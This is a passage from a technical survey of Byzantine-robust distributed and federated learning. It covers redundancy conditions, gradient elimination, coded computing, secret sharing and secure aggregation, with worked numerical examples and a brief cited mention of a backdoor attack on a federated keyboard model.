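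More recent papers on gradient coding also separate distributed training from federated learning. When Li and colleagues proposed CRA-DL in 2025, they again assumed a central server with access to a very large dataset. In the 2026 paper on LAD, Li and colleagues explain in a footnote that distributed training spreads work over devices to use their computing power. In federated learning, by contrast, the data are on the devices from the start, so training has to be distributed.

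### Copies expose false computation, not false data

Even a server with all three powers gets only limited protection from copies. Take a model with one parameter w that predicts y = w·x, and suppose the correct value of w is 2. The current value is 1. The loss for one example is half the squared error, so its gradient is (w·x − y)·x. A batch contains two examples, and someone has reversed the sign of both labels:

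| x | Correct label | Gradient with correct label | Recorded label | Gradient with recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 12 |
| Average | | −2.5 | | 7.5 |

The server gives the batch to three honest workers, who all compute a gradient of 7.5, so the vote is unanimous. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves from 1 to 0.25, although the correct labels would have moved it to 1.25. If one worker noticed the mistake and sent the correct gradient of −2.5, the other two would outvote it.

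DRACO passes this error on in full. DETOX's robust rule may limit the effect of 7.5 if the other batches are sound. That protection would come from comparing different data, not from the copies.

A server that can read the data can inspect the examples and remove suspicious ones, which it cannot do just by assigning work. In the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues point out that this cleaning generally requires access to the clients' data or to similar data, so it does not work directly in federated learning. Ordinary mistakes are also harder to find in federated learning. If a phone's software inverts the pixels of every image, the server cannot look at the images to find the error. Even in a data centre, cleaning does not stop every attack. Kairouz and colleagues cite work by Koh and colleagues showing that many cleaning methods fail against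 attackers who adapt to them.

### A client that invents its own data

In a data centre, the server usually chooses the data, so a Byzantine worker has to falsify a computation. A federated client can falsify the data instead and then compute everything correctly. If the server recomputed the gradient on the client's data, it would get the same answer. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) observe in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that such a client could hand over its entire dataset and prove that it had followed the procedure.

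They also show that invented data can be as harmful as invented gradients in some settings. They study personalised federated learning, in which each client n has its own model θₙ and all clients share a global model ρ. Training minimises the sum of each client's loss on its own data, plus a penalty for the distance between θₙ and ρ. The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, that the step size is constant, and that a client with enough honest data always ends up with nearly the model it wants. Under these assumptions, the targets that an attacker can make the global model reach by sending false gradients that converge to a fixed value are exactly those it can get arbitrarily close to with an invented dataset.

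The attacker first chooses a false local model and then invents data that fit it. In the earlier example of five workers, suppose each client fits a line y = θₙ·x, and the four honest ones have so much data that their own models stay at 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2. If the penalty is the squared distance, the best global model is the average of the five local ones. An attacker who wants it to be −3 needs a local model of −23, as before. The attacker can invent many examples such as x = 1 with y = −23, and x = 2 with y = −46. Training honestly on them gives a local model close to −23 and passes every check on the computation.

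Limiting each client's influence helps. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that replacing the squared distance with a smoothed version of the plain distance stopped attackers from manipulating the model arbitrarily. With the plain distance, the best global model in this example is the median, 1.9. Robust aggregation is based on limiting influence in this way, and it works the same whether the −23 comes from false data or a false calculation.

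The theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks, whose losses are not convex, or attacks that adapt during training. Kairouz and colleagues conjectured that false updates are more effective than false data, and they cite experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues that support this, especially when an attacker can join only a few rounds. Forcing attackers to compute honestly might therefore still reduce the damage they can do. But many more clients may be able to supply false data than to alter updates, because typing nonsense into a phone takes less skill than changing what its training software sends.

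Proving where data came from would solve part of the problem. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that systems should train only on data with a cryptographic signature from a known source, but note that a known source may still lie. Kairouz and colleagues suggest that a phone's hardware could certify that an update came from images taken by its camera. That would rule out images made on a computer, but the owner could still photograph a staged scene or give a genuine picture the wrong label.

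## Can similarity between clients' data replace assigned copies?

Similar data can replace assigned copies if the honest clients' data contain enough overlapping information about the best model. The clients do not need to have any records in common, and the server does not need to be able to read or assign records. However, the overlap must be about as large as copying would create, and even small errors in the data can remove the guarantee of finding the best model exactly.

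Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, identified the condition that the data must meet. It is usually called 2f-redundancy, where f stands for the number of Byzantine clients, written s here. Let Qᵢ(w) be client i's loss for the parameters w, and let H be the set of honest clients. 2f-redundancy holds if, for every group S of at least N − 2s honest clients,

argmin Σ_{i∈S} Qᵢ(w) = argmin Σ_{i∈H} Qᵢ(w)

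where argmin means the set of all w that make the sum as small as possible. In other words, training on any N − 2s honest clients leads to the same best models as training on all of them.

The server's goal here is exact fault tolerance, which means ending with a model that minimises the honest clients' total loss. Exact recovery, as in DRACO, is stricter because it requires the correct gradient in every round. But exact fault tolerance also covers false data, which assigned copies cannot expose. A client that computes correctly on invented examples counts as Byzantine because it reports a false loss.

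### Seven clients and a straight line

Suppose seven clients, numbered 0 to 6, fit a line y = a + b·x by least squares. Client i holds a single measurement, taken at x = i. The true line is y = 1 + 2x, so client 0 holds y = 1, client 1 holds y = 3, and so on. Clients 5 and 6 are Byzantine.

Each client holds a different measurement, and none can find the line alone. But N − 2s is 3, and any three honest points determine the line, so 2f-redundancy holds. If every client reported its point, the server could find the true line by looking for one that passes through five points. All five honest points lie on the true line. Any other line crosses it at most once, so it passes through at most one honest point and the two Byzantine ones.

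Now suppose client 4 is honest but its instrument reads 0.5 too high, so it records 9.5 instead of 9. The best line then depends on which clients the server uses:

| Honest clients used | Best a and b, exact data | Best a and b, with client 4's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.92 and 2.13 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.42 and 2.25 |
| All five | 1 and 2 | 0.90 and 2.10 |

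One small error in one client's data has broken the condition.

### Why exact fault tolerance requires the condition

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, give a short proof that resembles the argument against 2s copies. Suppose the model has one parameter, and the condition fails for some group S of N − 2s clients. The best value for S alone is 0, but the best value for S together with another s clients, X, is 1. The remaining s clients, Y, report losses that put the best value for S and Y together at −1. This could happen in two ways:

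1. The clients in Y are Byzantine and those in X are honest, so the correct answer is 1.
2. The clients in X are Byzantine and those in Y are honest, so the correct answer is −1.

The server receives the same reports in both cases, so a deterministic algorithm gives the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them. This holds even if the server receives every client's complete loss function, so more communication cannot remove the requirement.

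Gupta and Vaidya prove that the condition is also sufficient, using an algorithm in which every client sends the server its complete loss function. The server then searches for a group of N − s clients and a model that minimises the total loss of every subgroup of N − 2s within that group. The search always succeeds, because N − s honest clients form such a group. Whichever group the server finds, at most s of its members are Byzantine, so some subgroup of N − 2s is entirely honest. By 2f-redundancy, a model that is best for this subgroup is also best for all the honest clients. The algorithm works even when the losses aren't bowl-shaped.

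The method is not practical, though. With seven clients, two of them Byzantine, the server must consider 21 groups, each with ten subgroups. With 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, it must consider about 10 billion groups, each with more than 800 million subgroups. Sending a complete loss function can also reveal the client's data. In the example, client i's loss is (y − a − b·x)², and anyone who knows this as a function of a and b can work out x and y.

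### When the best models differ slightly

Liu and colleagues relax the condition to (2f, ε)-redundancy, which requires only that the best models for any N − s clients and for any N − 2s of those clients lie within a distance ε of each other. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε without this property. With it, an exhaustive search similar to Gupta and Vaidya's guarantees an error of at most 2ε, which is within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee.

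In the example with the faulty instrument, the best line for clients 2, 3 and 4 is 0.51 away from the best line for all five, with distance measured in the plane of a and b. So ε is at least 0.51, slightly more than the error in the reading.

Clients that fail to answer make the requirement stricter. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2022), in *Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning*, require the best models for any N − 2s − u clients to be close to those for the larger groups. This parallels the rule that the server needs 2s + u + 1 assigned copies. They also point out that any given set of losses satisfies the approximate condition for some ε. However, this ε may be too large to be useful.

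### Discarding the longest gradients

Comparative gradient elimination takes much less computation. In each round, the server sorts the N gradients by length, discards the s longest and adds up the rest. In the earlier five-worker example, it discards −23, and the average of the other four is 2.0. If the attacker sends −2.1 instead, the server discards the honest 2.2 and the average falls to 0.925, so the step is too short but still goes in the right direction.

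This works under 2f-redundancy because, for differentiable convex losses, the shared best model minimises each honest client's own loss. If two groups of N − 2s honest clients differ in only one member, the gradients in each group sum to zero at the shared best model, so the two clients that differ must have equal gradients. Any two honest clients can be that pair, so all honest clients have equal gradients there. Since these gradients also sum to zero, each one is zero.

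Honest gradients therefore shrink as the model approaches the solution. The server keeps a Byzantine gradient only if it discards an honest one that is at least as long, so the attacker has to send shorter and shorter gradients too.

How many attackers this can withstand depends on the shape of the losses. Let L be the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss, and λ the least curvature of their average. At a distance D from the solution, the average honest gradient pulls the model back with a strength of at least λD. Each surviving Byzantine gradient can push the wrong way with a strength of up to LD, and the server also loses an honest gradient of up to LD. The honest clients prevail if

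2sL < (N − s)λ

Since λ cannot exceed L, this always requires fewer than a third of the clients to be Byzantine. If the clients satisfy only the approximate condition, Liu and colleagues prove that the final error is at most

4Ls·ε / (αλ), with α = 1 − (s/N)(1 + 2L/λ)

The error is proportional to ε, but the factor can be large. Even in the most favourable case, where L = λ, the factor is 5.7 with one Byzantine client among ten and 57 with ten among a hundred, although a tenth of the clients are Byzantine in both cases.

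Liu and colleagues tested the method on a regression with six clients, one of them Byzantine, and an ε of 0.089. The curvatures they report, 2 and 0.712, make α slightly negative, so their theorem gives no guarantee here. The error was still only 0.024 when the attacker reversed its gradient, and less than 0.0001 when it sent very large random vectors. The trimmed mean had errors of 0.017 and 0.0015 under the same two attacks.

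*Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning* (Gupta, Liu and Vaidya, 2020) reports a larger test, which trained a network with 431,080 parameters on handwritten digits using 40 workers, eight of them Byzantine. Comparative gradient elimination did about as well as the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Multi-Krum, and took 0.57 seconds per round, while the other three took 0.90 to 2.47. But all the workers drew from the same data, and the attackers only reversed gradients or used false labels. An attack like A Little Is Enough, which keeps false gradients close to honest ones, would be a harder test for a rule that uses only the gradients' length.

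### Federated training with local steps

*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2021; journal version 2023) adapts the idea to federated averaging, where each client takes several local steps (τ) per round. The server discards the s returned models farthest from the one it sent out, then averages the other N − s with equal weight.

They assume 2f-redundancy, honest losses with curvature of at most L, an average honest loss with curvature of at least λ, and

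s / (N − s) ≤ λ / (3L)

Even with L = λ, this condition allows at most a quarter of the clients to be Byzantine. With L = 10λ, it allows at most one in 31. The seven-client example cannot meet the condition, because its two Byzantine clients make the left-hand side 2/5 and the right-hand side cannot exceed 1/3.

If clients compute exact gradients on all their data, the squared distance from the best model after k rounds is at most

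(1 − λτη/6)^k × the initial squared distance

for a step size η of at most λ/(16τL²). The error therefore shrinks exponentially to zero. But taking more local steps requires a proportionally smaller step size. With the largest step size allowed, the error falls by a fraction λ²/(96L²) per round, whatever τ is. A separate theorem for a single local step allows a larger step size and gives λ²/(24L²), which is four times as fast. The theory therefore shows that the defence tolerates local steps, but not that local steps save communication.

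If clients compute gradients on random samples, some error remains even with a very small step size. This remaining error is proportional to σ²·s/(N − s), where σ² is the variance of the sampled gradients, so larger samples reduce it.

In the experiments, 50 clients each estimated a list of ten numbers, all equal to 1, from 100 noisy observations. Between 8 and 24 Byzantine clients behaved honestly except that their observations were centred on 2. The method was consistently more accurate than Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, even with 16 or more attackers, above the theorem's limit of 12. Taking two local steps instead of one made the method more accurate but did not help the other rules. All the honest clients drew from the same source, so the experiments did not test clients with unlike data.

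*Resilient Federated Learning under Byzantine Attack in Distributed Nonconvex Optimization* (Dutta, Doan and Reed, 2023) extended the theory to some losses that are not bowl-shaped, provided the gradient is zero only where the loss is lowest. In simulations with 50 clients, training converged faster with three local steps than with one.

*Resilient Two-Time-Scale Local Stochastic Gradient Descent for Byzantine Federated Learning* (Dutta and Doan, 2024) removes the error floor caused by gradient sampling. Each client takes its local steps using a running average of its sampled gradients. The step size and the rate at which the average changes both shrink over time, and the squared error after k rounds falls in proportion to 1/k. Exact convergence is therefore possible, but the theorem's constants are so large that, even for the most favourable losses, the part of the bound that comes from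 the starting error takes more than ten trillion rounds to fall to a quarter of its initial value.

### Do real clients meet the condition?

Identical data sources would satisfy 2f-redundancy, but Liu and colleagues say that clients rarely have them. Even if they did, each client's finite sample would vary by chance, so the condition would hold only for the sources. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) describes the exact condition as hard to fulfil. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) still assumes it to obtain exact convergence in networks without a server.

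The condition is most plausible for sensors that measure the same physical system, where an engineer can add sensors until any N − 2s of them are enough. It is harder to meet for hospitals. If only 2s hospitals have treated a rare disease, the other N − 2s have no data on it, so a model can be best for them and still misdiagnose it. At least 2s + 1 hospitals must therefore have relevant patients if any s hospitals may be Byzantine. DRACO needs the same number of copies, but the hospitals can have different patients.

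2f-redundancy requires a smaller group of clients to have exactly the same best models as all the clients together. Large neural networks usually meet only part of this condition. If a network can fit all the clients' data perfectly, the models that do so are also best for the smaller group. But other models usually fit the smaller group's data perfectly too, including some that fail on the missing clients' data.

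### How redundancy differs from low heterogeneity

Data heterogeneity is how much honest gradients differ at a given model, while redundancy is about whether different groups of clients lead to the same final model. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) limits the spread of honest gradients to G² + B²·‖∇‖², as *Robust Distributed Learning* does. G captures disagreement that remains at the best model, and B captures disagreement that grows with the average gradient. The paper cites a proof that if s/N exceeds 1/(2 + B²), no algorithm can give a useful guarantee for all losses within this limit.

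In the line example without noise, G = 0 because every honest client's gradient is zero at the true line. But B² is above 9, so a guarantee based only on G and B can cover at most 9% Byzantine clients. In the example, 29% of the clients are Byzantine, and an exhaustive search still finds the exact line.

Conversely, low heterogeneity can imply redundancy. Suppose G = 0, the losses are convex, and N − 2s honest clients have a best model that the other s honest clients do not share. At that model, only those s clients have non-zero gradients, so B² must be at least N/s − 2. If s/N is below 1/(2 + B²), B² is too small for this to happen, so 2f-redundancy must hold. Gaucher and colleagues also show that gradient descent then converges to the exact solution with any sufficiently accurate robust rule, so comparative elimination is not the only option.

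If G is small but not zero, the clients' best models can be far apart. For example, if two clients' losses both have a curvature of 0.001 and their gradients differ by 0.01 everywhere, their best models are 10 apart.

### Can the server check the condition?

The server could test for redundancy without seeing the data by training a separate model on every possible group of N − 2s clients and comparing the results. This would take 35 training runs for seven clients, two of them possibly Byzantine, and about 47 trillion for 50 clients with ten possible attackers.

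Even a complete test would be hard to interpret. The models may differ because of an attack or because of unusual but honest data, and they may agree because Byzantine clients behaved honestly during the test and could attack later. An honest client can check whether the final model minimises its own loss, but this does not show whether other models would also minimise a smaller group's loss. The server's operator therefore has to assume a value of ε from what they know about the clients, such as whether they are sensors measuring the same system or hospitals treating similar patients.

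## Can clients share encoded data instead of raw data?

For simple models, clients can encode their records and spread them over other machines, so that the server can correct false answers and small groups of machines can't read the records. For deep neural networks, exact codes of this kind need far too many machines. Clients can instead share encoded updates, which let the server use robust aggregation without seeing any single update. But this does not recover the exact gradient, and each client may have to upload many times as much data as before.

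### Encoding the data once

Suppose there are four workers, one of them Byzantine, and two training examples with a single feature each, 2 and 5. The server draws a straight line through 2 at position 1 and 5 at position 2, which gives 8 at position 3 and 11 at position 4. Each worker stores the value at its own position.

The server now needs both examples multiplied by the parameter w = 0.5. Honest workers would return 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5, which again lie on a line. If worker 3 sends −23 instead of 4, the other three answers still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points. The server finds the line through those three and reads off the correct products, 1 and 2.5.

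The workers store four numbers for two examples, whereas three copies of each example would take six. The saving comes from workers 3 and 4, which each store one mixture of the two examples instead of both. This is consistent with the lower bound that Chen and colleagues proved for DRACO, because each example still influences three workers (the first example, for instance, affects the values at workers 1, 3 and 4).

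In a paper first posted in 2019, Data, Song and Diggavi (2019), in *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization*, apply this idea to generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. In these models the loss depends on an example only through a weighted sum of its features. Let X be a table with one row for each of n examples and one column for each of d features. The gradient is then

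Xᵀ · g(Xw)

where Xᵀ is the table with rows and columns exchanged, and g applies a simple function to each of the n entries of Xw. The only heavy work is two multiplications of a fixed table by a vector, so training proceeds in two rounds of messages per step:

1. Before training, the server encodes X and Xᵀ separately and gives each worker a part of both.
2. In each step, the server broadcasts w. Each worker multiplies its encoded part of X by w and returns the result.
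3. The server identifies the false answers, discards them, recovers Xw and applies g itself.
4. The server broadcasts the n resulting numbers. The workers multiply their encoded parts of Xᵀ by them, and the server corrects the answers again to obtain the gradient.

The server finds the Byzantine workers much as it does with DRACO's cyclic code.

The method recovers the exact gradient with any minority of Byzantine workers, and the workers together store

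2N / (N − 2s)

times as much as the original dataset. With 15 workers, five of them Byzantine, that is six times as much, while gradient coding needs eleven copies. Each worker does three times as much computation as in unprotected training, instead of eleven times. The advantage is larger in big clusters. With 1,000 workers and 100 attackers, the storage factor is 2.5 instead of 201. But the advantage vanishes as the attackers approach half the workforce: with seven Byzantine workers among 15, the encoded data take up 30 times the original space, and plain copies only 15.

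Each worker uploads (n + d)/(N − 2s) numbers per step, while a DRACO worker uploads d. In the cluster with 15 workers, each worker uploads less than half as much as a DRACO worker if there are as many examples as features. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 features, each worker uploads 2,200 numbers, while a DRACO worker uploads 1,000.

### Why the code fails for deep networks

The correction relies on the workers' task being linear, meaning that the answer for a mixture of examples is the same mixture of the separate answers. If the four workers in the small example squared their values, they would return 4, 25, 64 and 121. These honest answers do not lie on a line, so the server could not recognise a false one.

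Logistic regression also has a non-linear step, but only one, which the server computes between the two rounds. A deep network has a non-linear step after nearly every layer. The server could recover the first layer's output in the same way, but that output changes whenever the parameters change. The server would therefore have to encode and send out every layer's output in each training step, and would end up doing much of the work it was meant to distribute.

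### Can the code also hide the data?

The encoding described so far does not protect private records. In the construction that Data and colleagues use to keep encoding fast, N − 2s of the workers store unmixed examples. With 15 workers and five attackers, five workers would each hold a fifth of the raw data.

Secret sharing hides data by mixing in random numbers. In the scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret number is the value of a random line at position 0. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only remainders after division by 11 count. The owner draws a random slope, say 4, and gives out the line's values at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the secret. One share alone reveals nothing, because for every possible secret, exactly one slope would have produced that share. To hide the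 secret from T colluding holders, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree T instead of a line.

*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) combines data hiding with error correction. The method works for any computation that is a polynomial of the data, meaning that it only adds and multiplies. The server divides the data into K pieces, adds T random pieces of the same size, and finds the polynomial of degree K + T − 1 that passes through all of them. Each worker receives the polynomial's value at some other position and computes the function f on it. The correct answers lie on another polynomial, of degree at most (K + T − 1) · deg f. For example, the squares 4, 25, 64 and 121 lie on a parabola, and with a fifth worker the server could correct one false answer among the five.

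With up to s false answers and u missing ones, the method works if

(K + T − 1) · deg f + u + 2s + 1 ≤ N

Tolerating one more missing answer therefore takes one more worker, tolerating one more Byzantine worker takes two more, and hiding the data from one more colluder takes deg f more. Yu and colleagues give an example in which eight workers square two matrices. The scheme hides the matrices from any single worker and tolerates one missing answer and one false one.

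The gradient of a linear regression has degree 2 in the data. With 15 workers, five of them Byzantine and none missing, the choices are these:

| Colluders kept ignorant (T) | Pieces (K) | Total storage, in datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 or more | Impossible | – |

An attacker who controls five workers can presumably also read what they store, so protection against two colluders is not enough. To keep the data private from all s Byzantine workers, T must be at least s, and linear regression then needs at least 4s + 1 workers. With five Byzantine workers, that means at least 21 workers in total, each storing encoded data as large as the whole dataset.

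Federated clients could use the method without a server seeing their data. Each client would split its records into K pieces and send every other client one encoded share, in a single upload about N/K times the size of its dataset. If all clients used the same positions, each could sum its results over all the shares it held and return only d numbers per step. This might be practical for a regression among hospitals, although a Byzantine hospital could still share invented records.

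Deep networks are again the obstacle. Even if squaring replaced the usual non-linear functions, the output of ten such layers would have degree 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the input, so protecting against each additional colluder would require 1,024 more workers. Older protocols for secure computation keep the degree low by having the machines exchange fresh shares after each multiplication, which requires many more rounds of communication.

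Lagrange coded computing also has a numerical problem, because it was designed for exact arithmetic with whole numbers. *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) argues that it scales badly because numbers overflow and high-degree polynomials amplify small errors. The paper's alternative also covers functions that are not polynomials, but it recovers answers only approximately. The server draws a smooth curve through the inputs, gives each worker a point on it, and fits another smooth curve to the answers. Because this second curve cannot bend sharply, a false answer within a known range can shift it by only a limited amount. With s attackers among N workers, the squared error is at most of the order of (s/N)^(6/5), so it disappears in large clusters if the attackers' share shrinks towards zero. If one worker in ten is always Byzantine,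 adding workers does not improve the guarantee. Moradi and colleagues tested the method on the outputs of trained neural networks, which is easier than training one. The server also has to hold the inputs, and the method does not hide them from the workers.

### Coded federated learning

*Coded Federated Learning* (Dhakal, Prakash and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler way to share data, designed to stop slow phones and poor connections from holding up a linear regression. Before training, each client multiplies its table of records by a random matrix that it keeps secret. This produces a table of parity data, where each row is a random mixture of the client's records. The client uploads this table once, and the server adds up the tables from all the clients.

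In each round, the server waits a limited time for the clients' gradients, then makes up for any that are missing by computing a gradient on the combined parity data. This works because the effect of the random mixing cancels out on average, leaving approximately the gradient of the original records. When creating its parity data, each client gives more weight to records whose gradients are likely to arrive late.

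In a simulation with 24 devices of unequal speed, coding made training up to nearly four times as fast, but it gave no gain when the devices were equally fast. In one setting, coding made training 2.5 times as fast but increased the data transferred by a factor of 1.8. Each device in that setting held 300 records and uploaded 1,152 rows of parity data, nearly four times the size of its raw data.

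Dhakal and colleagues say that the server cannot decode the raw data because it does not know the random matrices, but they leave a formal privacy analysis to later work. *Coding for Straggler Mitigation in Federated Learning* (2021) argues that parity data leak information, so the method is less private than ordinary federated learning. In the extreme case of a client with only one record, every parity row is a multiple of that record. With more records, the parity data still preserve the relations between features that a regression needs, so the server can estimate them for a single hospital.

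Later schemes reduce the leak in two ways. The first is secure aggregation of the parity data, which *Coded Computing for Low-Latency Federated Learning over Wireless Edge Networks* (2020) suggests so that the server sees only the combined table. The paper also extends the method to some non-linear tasks by transforming the features first, but leaves neural networks to future work. In the second, devices add a random pad to their data before sharing it with one another, which hides the data completely from anyone who does not know the pad. According to *Computational Code-Based Privacy in Coded Federated Learning* (2022), this preserves the privacy of ordinary federated learning. *CodedPaddedFL and CodedSecAgg* (2021) presents two schemes that spread redundant data over the devices, so the server can update the model using answers from only some of them.

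All these schemes protect against missing answers but not false ones. A Byzantine client could even do more lasting damage than usual, because uploading false parity data once would distort the server's own calculation in every later round.

### A sum leaves nothing to vote on

Secure aggregation makes Byzantine clients harder to catch. In the standard method, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the updates 1.8, 2.2 and −23, and the last one is false. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 40, clients 1 and 3 on −15, and clients 2 and 3 on 7. The lower-numbered client always adds the number:

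| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | +40 − 15 | 26.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | −40 + 7 | −30.8 |
| 3 | −23 | +15 − 7 | −15 |
| Sum | −19 | 0 | −19 |

The sum is correct, but the server cannot tell from the messages that client 3 is the attacker. The median of the messages would be meaningless. Having three clients compute the same gradient would not help either, because even honest clients would send unrelated messages, so the server could not take a majority vote.

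*Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) cites an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on a federated keyboard model trained with secure aggregation. Two compromised phones, fewer than one in 10,000, were enough to make the model suggest the attacker's words 94% of the time after a trigger.

One compromise is to divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group sums. Each client still uploads roughly one update. But with 40 clients in groups of five, four attackers could spoil four of the eight sums, and each honest update would be hidden in a sum of only five. Larger groups give more privacy but make the attackers harder to find.

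Clients could also hide their updates by adding random noise, which is how differential privacy works. Allouah and colleagues cite a lower bound for the case in which clients trust nobody, not even the server. When estimating an average, the squared error is then at least of the order of

s/(Nε²) + d/(Nε²) + (s/N)·G²

leaving aside logarithmic factors. A smaller ε means stricter privacy, and G² measures how much honest clients differ. Halving ε quadruples the part of the error that comes from attackers and privacy together, so noise gives the attackers cover. Secret sharing avoids this, because the random numbers cancel exactly.

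### Sharing updates instead of data

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) uses secret sharing to run a robust rule on updates that the server never sees. Each round of its scheme, BREA, has five steps.

1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers and sends every other client a secret share of it. It also publishes commitments, which let the others check that the shares belong together.
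2. For every pair of updates, each client computes the squared distance between the two shares it holds and sends the result to the server.
3. These results lie on a polynomial of degree 2T, so the server can correct false ones and recover the true distances.
4. The server uses the distances to choose a set of updates with Multi-Krum and announces the choice.
5. Each client adds up its shares of the chosen updates and sends the total. The server corrects any errors again and decodes the sum.

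If the server chooses m updates, BREA needs

N ≥ 2s + 1 + max(m + 2, u + 2T)

In tests with 40 clients, up to 12 of them Byzantine, it converged about as fast as federated averaging.

The shares in BREA guarantee that the server computes the distances and the final sum correctly. Unlike the copies in DRACO, they don't let other clients repeat the gradient computation. Only Multi-Krum can stop a false update, and it has all the weaknesses of robust aggregation. The server also learns the distances between updates, which a perfectly private scheme would hide.

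However, every client must send a full-length share to every other client. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) reduces this communication by splitting each update into K pieces and hiding them all in one polynomial, so each share is only 1/K as long. Clients then need a second set of shares to compute distances, but the total is still smaller when K is above 2. The commitments also no longer grow with the length of the update.

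ByITFL, the scheme in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025), also conceals the distances. The server computes its own update from a small dataset that represents all the clients' data. The clients use their shares to calculate how well each update agrees with the server's, weight it accordingly, and return only the weighted sum. Even with unlimited computing power, the server or up to T colluding clients could learn nothing beyond what that sum reveals. But the server needs representative data, which may be hard to find for hospital records.

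The table compares each client's uploads per round. The example has 40 clients, eight of them Byzantine, four colluders and no missing answers. The largest K that the conditions allow is then eight for ByzSecAgg and at most four for ByITFL.

| Scheme | Numbers uploaded per client | In the example | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | d | d | Every update |
| BREA | N·d + N(N − 1)/2, plus commitments of about T·d | About 44d | A sum and all distances |
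| ByzSecAgg | 2N·d/K + 3N(N − 1)/2, plus short commitments | About 10d | A sum and all distances |
| ByITFL | Of the order of N³·d/K + N⁴ | Of the order of 16,000d | A weighted sum |

A client training McMahan and colleagues' language model of about five million parameters would upload about 200 megabytes per round with ByzSecAgg and nearly 900 with BREA, instead of 20. With ByITFL, it would upload hundreds of gigabytes, to within a constant factor. Xia and colleagues also offer LoByITFL, a variant that needs much less communication but relies on a trusted third party to hand out random numbers before training. The third party has no role after that.

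### Clients with unlike data

So and colleagues prove that BREA converges only when clients draw their data from the same source. Nearest-neighbour mixing helps when clients' data differ, provided the server can see the updates. Mixing is hard to do privately, because neither the server nor the colluding clients may learn anyone's update or which updates are neighbours.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this by combining verifiable secret sharing with private information retrieval. Verifiable secret sharing lets clients check one another's shares, as the commitments do in BREA, but doesn't assume that the attacker's computing power is limited. Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an item from several machines without revealing which item it is. In its symmetric form, they also learn nothing about the other items. The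 server can therefore obtain a combination of updates without telling the clients whose updates went into it.

The scheme can reduce communication by using zero-order estimation instead of full gradients. A client moves the parameters slightly in a random direction, measures how much the loss changes, and reports that one number. Everyone can generate the same directions from a common seed, so nobody has to send them. With 100 directions, a client has 100 numbers to share per round, whatever the size of the model. Sending one full-length share to each of 40 clients would then take 4,000 numbers, compared with about 200 million for the five-million-parameter model. However, each step is less accurate because 100 directions capture very little of a gradient with five million entries, so training may need many more rounds.

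## How much communication does redundancy cost?

Copying work does not have to lengthen any worker's messages, and with enough copies a code can even shorten them. But copying takes extra computation, so if each example is processed r times, the same workers get through only 1/r as many distinct examples in the same time. If the operator adds workers to make up for this, total traffic usually grows, because each new worker also downloads the model and uploads a result. Local steps and lossy compression, which federated learning already uses, can cut communication much more than such codes do, without repeating any work.

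### What has to cross the network

Redundant training uses the network for four purposes. The server places data on the workers before training and may reshuffle that data later. It also sends out the model and collects the results in every round. The table compares the traffic with r copies to the traffic without copies.

| | How often | Same number of workers | r times as many workers |
|---|---|---|---|
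| Placing the data | Once | r times as much | r times as much |
| Reshuffling the data | Every round, every few rounds or never | Up to r times as much | Up to r times as much |
| Sending the model out | Every round | No change | r times as much |
| Sending results back | Every round | No change, or less with a suitable code | r times as much, or less with a suitable code |

Suppose 20 workers train a model with 100 million parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, and each worker has time to process 100 examples per round. The model and each gradient take up 400 megabytes apiece. Without redundancy, a round covers 2,000 examples and the workers upload 8 gigabytes in total. If five workers process each example, which is enough to tolerate two Byzantine workers, the total upload is still 8 gigabytes, but the round covers only 400 distinct examples. To cover 2,000 again, each worker could process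 500 examples, which takes five times as long, or the operator could use 100 workers, which would upload 40 gigabytes.

These figures apply when each worker combines its gradients into a single message, as in DRACO. Workers send more in schemes that use a separate vote for each piece, such as ByzShield and Aspis.

Needing fewer copies saves traffic when it lets the operator use fewer workers. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten Byzantine workers in which 11 workers replace the 21 that voting requires. Total upload falls by 48%, because the extra messages for settling disagreements are tiny compared with the gradients.

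### Moving the data

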